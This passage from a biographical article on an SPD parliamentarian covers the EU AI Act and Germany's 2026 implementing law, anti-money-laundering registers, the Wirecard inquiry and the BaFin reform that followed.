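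The group had somewhat less success with its later demands. Article 6(3) lets providers treat a system on the high-risk list as harmless if it performs only minor or preparatory tasks, an exception similar to the one Marvi had opposed in 2022. Most providers of listed systems can still assess their own products under Article 43. The ban on emotion recognition applies only to workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

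### Germany's implementing law of 2026

Germany needed a national law to name the supervisory authorities for the AI Act, as it had for the Digital Services Act. The traffic light coalition broke up without passing one. Its successor, a coalition of the CDU, CSU and SPD, brought a bill to the Bundestag in March 2026, a year after Zimmermann left.

Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, presented it on 20 March. Wildberger (2026) said in *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* that the government had deliberately avoided creating a new AI authority. Companies would mostly keep the regulators they already knew. The Federal Network Agency would coordinate these regulators, run a central complaints office and offer companies a sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems. He said that constitutional law limited further centralisation because Germany's states have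 their own administrations.

The AI industry liked the choice of agency but doubted that it would have enough resources. Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, wrote for the German AI association that the bill provided 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency. Spain's AI authority had about 55 staff for a somewhat narrower job and a much smaller industry. He also worried that the states would supervise AI in their own public bodies and that the agency's guidance would not bind them. He approved of an independent chamber within the agency for sensitive fields such as policing, border control and the courts.

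The Bundestag debated the bill again on 11 June, as announced in Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported its passage the next day. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then let it proceed. In *KI-MIG*, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies (TÜV) welcomed the decision and called for the authorities to build up capacity quickly. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Germany therefore got its supervisory authority more than four years after Zimmermann and Marvi had asked for one to be set up early.

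The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most requirements for high-risk AI were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The proposal was still under negotiation in March 2026, when Wildberger said that his government was pressing for changes to the Act.

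### Objections from industry and civil rights groups

Several experts at the hearing of May 2024 disagreed that the GDPR was a model to follow. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, said its implementation had failed because even Germany's states interpreted it differently. He considered the AI Act unnecessary because existing laws already covered AI, and he thought its definitions of AI and of high risk were too vague. Robert Kilian, who spoke for the AI association at the hearing, was less hostile to the Act but also complained about uneven data protection. Founders had told him that dealing with the authorities was far more demanding in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich.

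The SPD had a partial answer to this. In December 2023, Marvi and Zorn had called for one strong authority and warned against scattering responsibility, which was close to what Kilian wanted. The 2026 law only partly met this demand. Rößner, the committee's chair, answered Glauner's more basic objection in November 2023. She argued that clear rules give companies legal certainty, and that more of them would then use AI. Surveys she cited showed that only about 15% used it at the time. Her argument is plausible, but it depends on the rules being clear, which Glauner disputed.

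Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association did not want a start-up's first five employees to be working on compliance. She also questioned the hope Zimmermann and Marvi had expressed in 2022 that Europe would set a worldwide standard, because other countries were regulating much more lightly and she saw no serious effort to copy the EU's approach. Kilian Groß of the European Commission was more optimistic and told the committee that other countries were now considering limits for AI too.

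Civil rights groups mostly agreed with the 2022 demands and objected that the Act did not go far enough. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, wanted a register of every AI system in the public sector. He cited estimates that only 5 to 15% of systems would count as high-risk and appear in the EU database. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation pointed out that the Act's ban on biometric identification did not cover private companies and wanted Germany to extend it to them.

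Vieth-Ditlmann also rejected the distinction between real-time facial recognition and later searches of recordings. He argued that both can discourage people from attending demonstrations, and that later searches even give the authorities a reason to store more video. Zimmermann and Marvi had made no such distinction in their red line. The government did, and in November 2023 Malte Büttner of the justice ministry defended it in the Digital Committee. He said that searching recordings for a particular suspect was quite different from identifying everyone who walks past a camera. Zorn asked him twice whether the police would need a judge's approval for such searches and did not get a clear answer. Under Article 26(10) of the final Act, the police generally need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they must request within 48 hours.

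## Financial supervision, money laundering and the Wirecard inquiry

Zimmermann's second field was finance. He sat on the Finance Committee alongside his digital work, according to re:publica's information for 2019. The committee has control over legislation because it leads on bills about taxes, banks and money laundering. Zimmermann was also the SPD's rapporteur on money laundering and terrorist financing.

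### The register of company owners

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income. Launderers often hold property through companies whose real owners are hard to identify. The EU's fourth anti-money-laundering directive therefore required every member state to keep a register of beneficial owners. These are the people who ultimately own or control a company, usually through more than 25% of its shares or votes.

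EU negotiators agreed on the fourth anti-money laundering directive in December 2014. The next day, Zimmermann welcomed its register in *Vierte Anti-Geldwäsche-Richtlinie stärkt Verbrechensbekämpfung* and cited estimates that criminals laundered almost 60 billion euros a year in Germany alone. When the German law implementing the directive reached the Bundestag in March 2017, Zimmermann (2017) again singled out the register, called the transparency register in the law, in *Umsetzung der vierten Geldwäsche-Richtlinie*.

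The first version of the register had a large gap because a company did not have to report its owners if another public register, such as the commercial register, already showed them. Anyone looking for an owner might have to search several databases. A second law opened the register to the general public from January 2020. *Bericht*, by Müller, Zimmermann and colleagues, gave the chamber the Finance Committee's account of that law. Zimmermann was one of its four rapporteurs, and two of the others, Florian Toncar of the FDP and Fabio De Masi of the Left, later sat with him on the Wirecard inquiry.

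A third law, the *Transparenzregister- und Finanzinformationsgesetz*, closed the gap in 2021. It required practically all companies to report their owners directly. The government's bill was meant to prepare the register to be connected with those of other EU states and to improve the use of financial information against serious crime. The Finance Committee approved it on 9 June 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2021).

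In *Geldwäschebekämpfung wird gestärkt*, Zimmermann (2021) argued that a full register was needed to link the national registers and so trace illegal money across borders. He also described the Bundestag's changes. Associations had to be in the register because they do business too, but in most cases the authorities would copy their details from the register of associations. Charities could already apply for exemption from the fees, and the new law reduced this to a single simplified application, with none required from 2024. These small changes spared many volunteers paperwork, and Zimmermann could fairly claim some credit because the committee had negotiated them with the finance ministry.

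The register still depends on companies telling the truth about their owners. It also became less open in November 2022, when the European Court of Justice ruled that access for the general public violated the right to privacy.

### Who supervises whom

BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, checks whether banks follow the money laundering rules. The federal states supervise estate agents, car dealers and other businesses outside the financial sector through more than 300 authorities. In August 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards in this field, published a review of Germany. In *Finanzkriminalität entschieden bekämpfen*, Zimmermann (2022) interpreted the review as a satisfactory grade that left a clear need for action, and he called for centralised supervision.

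Some of the changes Zimmermann wanted became law. In *Effektive Umsetzung von Sanktionen*, Zimmermann and Kasper (2022) presented a law of 1 December 2022 that created a central federal office to act against people under sanctions. In October 2023 Zimmermann and Matthias Hauer of the CDU signed the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2023) as rapporteurs for another law, which let the Financial Intelligence Unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, concentrate on the riskier ones. A larger bill that would have set up a federal office against financial crime and coordinated the states' supervisors lapsed when the coalition broke up.

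### The collapse of Wirecard

Wirecard, a company based near Munich, processed card and online payments. In autumn 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. In June 2020 it admitted that its accounts were wrong, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021) reported a hole of 1.9 billion euros in Wirecard's books. Police arrested the chief executive, Markus Braun. Another board member, Jan Marsalek, fled.

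The *Financial Times* had reported irregularities at Wirecard for years. In February 2019, after a new series of articles, BaFin temporarily banned new short positions (bets that a share price will fall) in Wirecard. It also filed a criminal complaint against journalists. Both steps made Wirecard look like the victim of speculators.

BaFin did ask the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (DPR), a private body, to examine Wirecard's accounts. Under Germany's two-stage system at the time, the panel went first and BaFin normally had to wait for it. Supervision was also weak on money laundering, which was closer to Zimmermann's speciality. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank but classed the parent company as a technology business, and no authority effectively checked the parent for money laundering.

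On 24 July, within a month of the insolvency, Binding, Daldrup and Zimmermann (2020) wrote in *Wirecard-Skandal* that the private audit firms had largely failed and that their shortcomings had kept the fraud hidden. They put the state's weaknesses second and traced them to the two-stage system. They wanted companies to change auditors more often, auditing to be visibly separated from consulting, and BaFin to have more powers over listed companies. They also wanted BaFin to supervise any company important to the financial sector, whatever it called itself.

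The three men were responding to an action plan by Olaf Scholz, the SPD finance minister, whose ministry oversaw BaFin. They praised him for acting promptly. The SPD named Scholz as its candidate for chancellor that August, and after that any finding against BaFin was also a problem for the party's election campaign.

### How the inquiry worked

A committee of inquiry investigates the government on the Bundestag's behalf. It can summon witnesses, demand files and appoint outside investigators. Witnesses who deliberately lie to it commit an offence. It cannot convict or dismiss anyone, and its report is not binding. The Basic Law requires the Bundestag to set one up if a quarter of its members ask, which makes it one of the opposition's strongest tools.

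The FDP, the Left and the Greens used this right after several Finance Committee meetings left them dissatisfied. They held about 30% of the seats, so the governing parties could not have stopped them. The CDU/CSU and the SPD abstained in the preparatory committee, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wahlprüfung, Immunität und Geschäftsordnung* (2020). The inquiry began on 1 October 2020. It was to establish what the government and its agencies had known about Wirecard since 2014, whether they had done their duty and whether they had promoted the company's interests.

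The committee had nine full members, two of them from the SPD, Zimmermann and Cansel Kiziltepe. Kay Gottschalk of the AfD chaired it. Each group has a lead member, or *Obmann*, who settles the programme with the others. Hauer had this role for the CDU/CSU. It is unconfirmed whether Zimmermann had it for the SPD. The committee's membership lists do not mark the SPD's lead member, and the other evidence conflicts. Zimmermann spoke to the press at hearings, but Kiziltepe opened the final debate for the group.

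The inquiry committee questioned audit firm staff on 26 November 2020, as the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/8* (2020) records, and Zimmermann gave a press statement that day. Raimund Röseler, who ran BaFin's banking supervision, testified on 26 February 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/26* (2021).

In March the committee appointed special investigators led by Martin Wambach, according to *1 BGs 340/21*, a Federal Court of Justice decision on the handling of the evidence. The investigators examined the work of EY, which had audited Wirecard until its collapse. They found that EY had raised some 20 issues in its audit for 2016 but approved the accounts based on late answers from Wirecard's board, without obtaining documents to prove them, BNN Bloomberg reported.

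EY replied that the fraud had deceived it too and that its auditors had worked professionally and in good faith, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* (2021). But in 2023 the audit regulator fined EY 500,000 euros and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

### Scholz as a witness

Scholz testified on 22 April 2021, five months before the election. In his opening statement, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2021), he said that the government bore no responsibility for the fraud. He said it had gone undetected for eleven years because the auditors approved every set of accounts. He also said that BaFin had acted within its legal powers, but conceded that the supervisory system had been too weak for a criminal attack on this scale. Zimmermann and his colleagues had taken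 essentially the same position the previous July.

The ban on short selling was the most awkward point for Scholz. He said he had learned of it from the news on 18 February 2019 and had emailed his state secretary, Jörg Kukies, to ask what he needed to know. According to a ministry memo that reached his office three days later, BaFin was investigating in all directions, and he concluded that everything necessary was under way. He called the claim that BaFin or his ministry had protected Wirecard an "absurd fairy tale".

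Hauer later told the Bundestag that Scholz's office and Kukies had been involved in the ban from the start. Both accounts can be true if Scholz's officials did not inform him. In that case, the ministry would still have known about the ban in advance and let it go ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the auditors and the law had failed.

### Findings and dissent

The committee handed over its report on 22 June 2021, after 52 meetings. Its members largely agreed in criticising EY for approving the accounts year after year, but disagreed about how much the state and Scholz were to blame.

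DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021) reported that the final report also faulted the finance ministry for failing to detect the fraud. The governing parties disagreed about who was to blame. Hauer, whose party governed with the SPD, called Scholz a "silent minister with implausible lapses of memory" and said the ministry should have stopped the short-selling ban, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Kiziltepe defended Scholz and argued that EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud.

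The FDP, the Left and the Greens submitted a joint dissenting opinion. DW's *Wirecard* (2021) reported on 7 June that a 675-page opposition draft had already held Scholz politically responsible for BaFin's failure and also criticised Merkel. According to BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*, the three parties blamed "collective supervisory failures", political cronyism and the wish for a German digital champion.

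Toncar set out their strongest evidence in the Bundestag debate of 25 June (*Stenografischer Bericht 237. Sitzung*, 2021). Besides the warnings in newspapers, the Bundesbank had put concerns in writing, German banks had filed reports of suspected money laundering, and tax officials had alerted prosecutors in Munich. He concluded that the authorities could have uncovered the fraud early. This weakens the SPD's argument, because the authorities did not need EY to tell them that something was wrong.

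The AfD rejected the majority's assessment in its own dissent, *Sondervotum der Fraktion der Alternative für Deutschland im Untersuchungsausschuss Wirecard* (2021). Gottschalk said the state had failed at every level and demanded that Scholz resign. He also complained that the committee had stopped too early. He would have liked to question Wolfgang Schäuble of the CDU, finance minister until 2017.

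When Hauer said in that debate that nobody had supervised Wirecard for money laundering, Zimmermann called out that Schäuble had apparently been asleep all those years. He had a point, since much of the fraud took place while Schäuble ran the finance ministry, but his remark did not address the short-selling ban, which came a year into Scholz's term. When Hauer complained that nobody at the ministry had lost their job, Zimmermann asked whether Andreas Scheuer, the CSU transport minister with scandals of his own, was still in office. He dismissed Gottschalk's call for Merkel to sack Scholz as embarrassing.

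Hauer accused the SPD of treating its main task on the committee as protecting Scholz, and noted that Kiziltepe's speech had not mentioned BaFin. Carsten Schneider, a senior SPD member, called this a malicious insinuation. Kiziltepe had said that former CDU and CSU politicians lobbied for Wirecard, including for its entry into the Chinese market. Both parties had electoral reasons for their choice of target. The SPD's emphasis on auditors also suited it, because the audit regulator came under the economics ministry, led by Peter Altmaier of the CDU. Hauer's charge was partly fair when applied to Zimmermann, who had called for a stronger BaFin from the beginning but aimed his criticism of ministers at the CDU and CSU.

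### The reform of BaFin

The Bundestag passed the main reform, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, on 20 May 2021, a month before the inquiry reported. The act grew out of Scholz's 2020 action plan, and he had urged the committee's members to pass it soon. Kiziltepe (2021), the SPD's rapporteur, presented it in *Konsequenzen aus dem Wirecard-Betrug*.

The law abolished the two-stage system. Since 2022 BaFin has examined company accounts itself, and can demand information from third parties and carry out forensic investigations. Listed companies must change auditors at least every ten years, and their auditors face a higher limit on damages for ordinary negligence and no limit for gross negligence. The law also restricted the consulting work auditors may do for companies they audit and banned BaFin staff from trading many securities.

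Most of what Zimmermann and his colleagues had asked for in July 2020 therefore became law within a year. Their demands closely followed a plan the minister had already announced, so this is weak evidence of their influence. The parties also disputed credit for the reforms. When Hauer told the Bundestag that they bore the CDU and CSU's signature, Kiziltepe called out that they had all been SPD proposals.

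BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, left in 2021. Binding, in *Schritt von Felix Hufeld verdient Respekt*, approved of his decision to leave the reorganisation to a successor. Mark Branson, previously head of the Swiss financial regulator, took over that August. Zimmermann and the rest of the Finance Committee had questioned Branson in public on 14 April, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 130. Sitzung* (2021).

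### Posts outside parliament

Zimmermann also sat on BaFin's administrative council, which monitors the authority's management and approves its budget. Five of the council's 17 voting members come from the Bundestag, and he was one of them on 2 January 2018, according to the Bundestag (2018).

The SPD nominated Zimmermann again for BaFin's administrative council on 16 March 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Verwaltungsrates bei der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht* (2022). Four of the five nominees that year, including Hauer and Gottschalk, had been full or deputy members of the Wirecard inquiry. BaFin's *Members of the Administrative Council* (2022) lists Zimmermann as a member in December 2022. In January 2026 the SPD nominated Johannes Schraps, previously Zimmermann's deputy on the council, for the party's seat.

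In 2018 Zimmermann joined the political advisory board of the SPD's business forum, an association through which companies keep in contact with the party.
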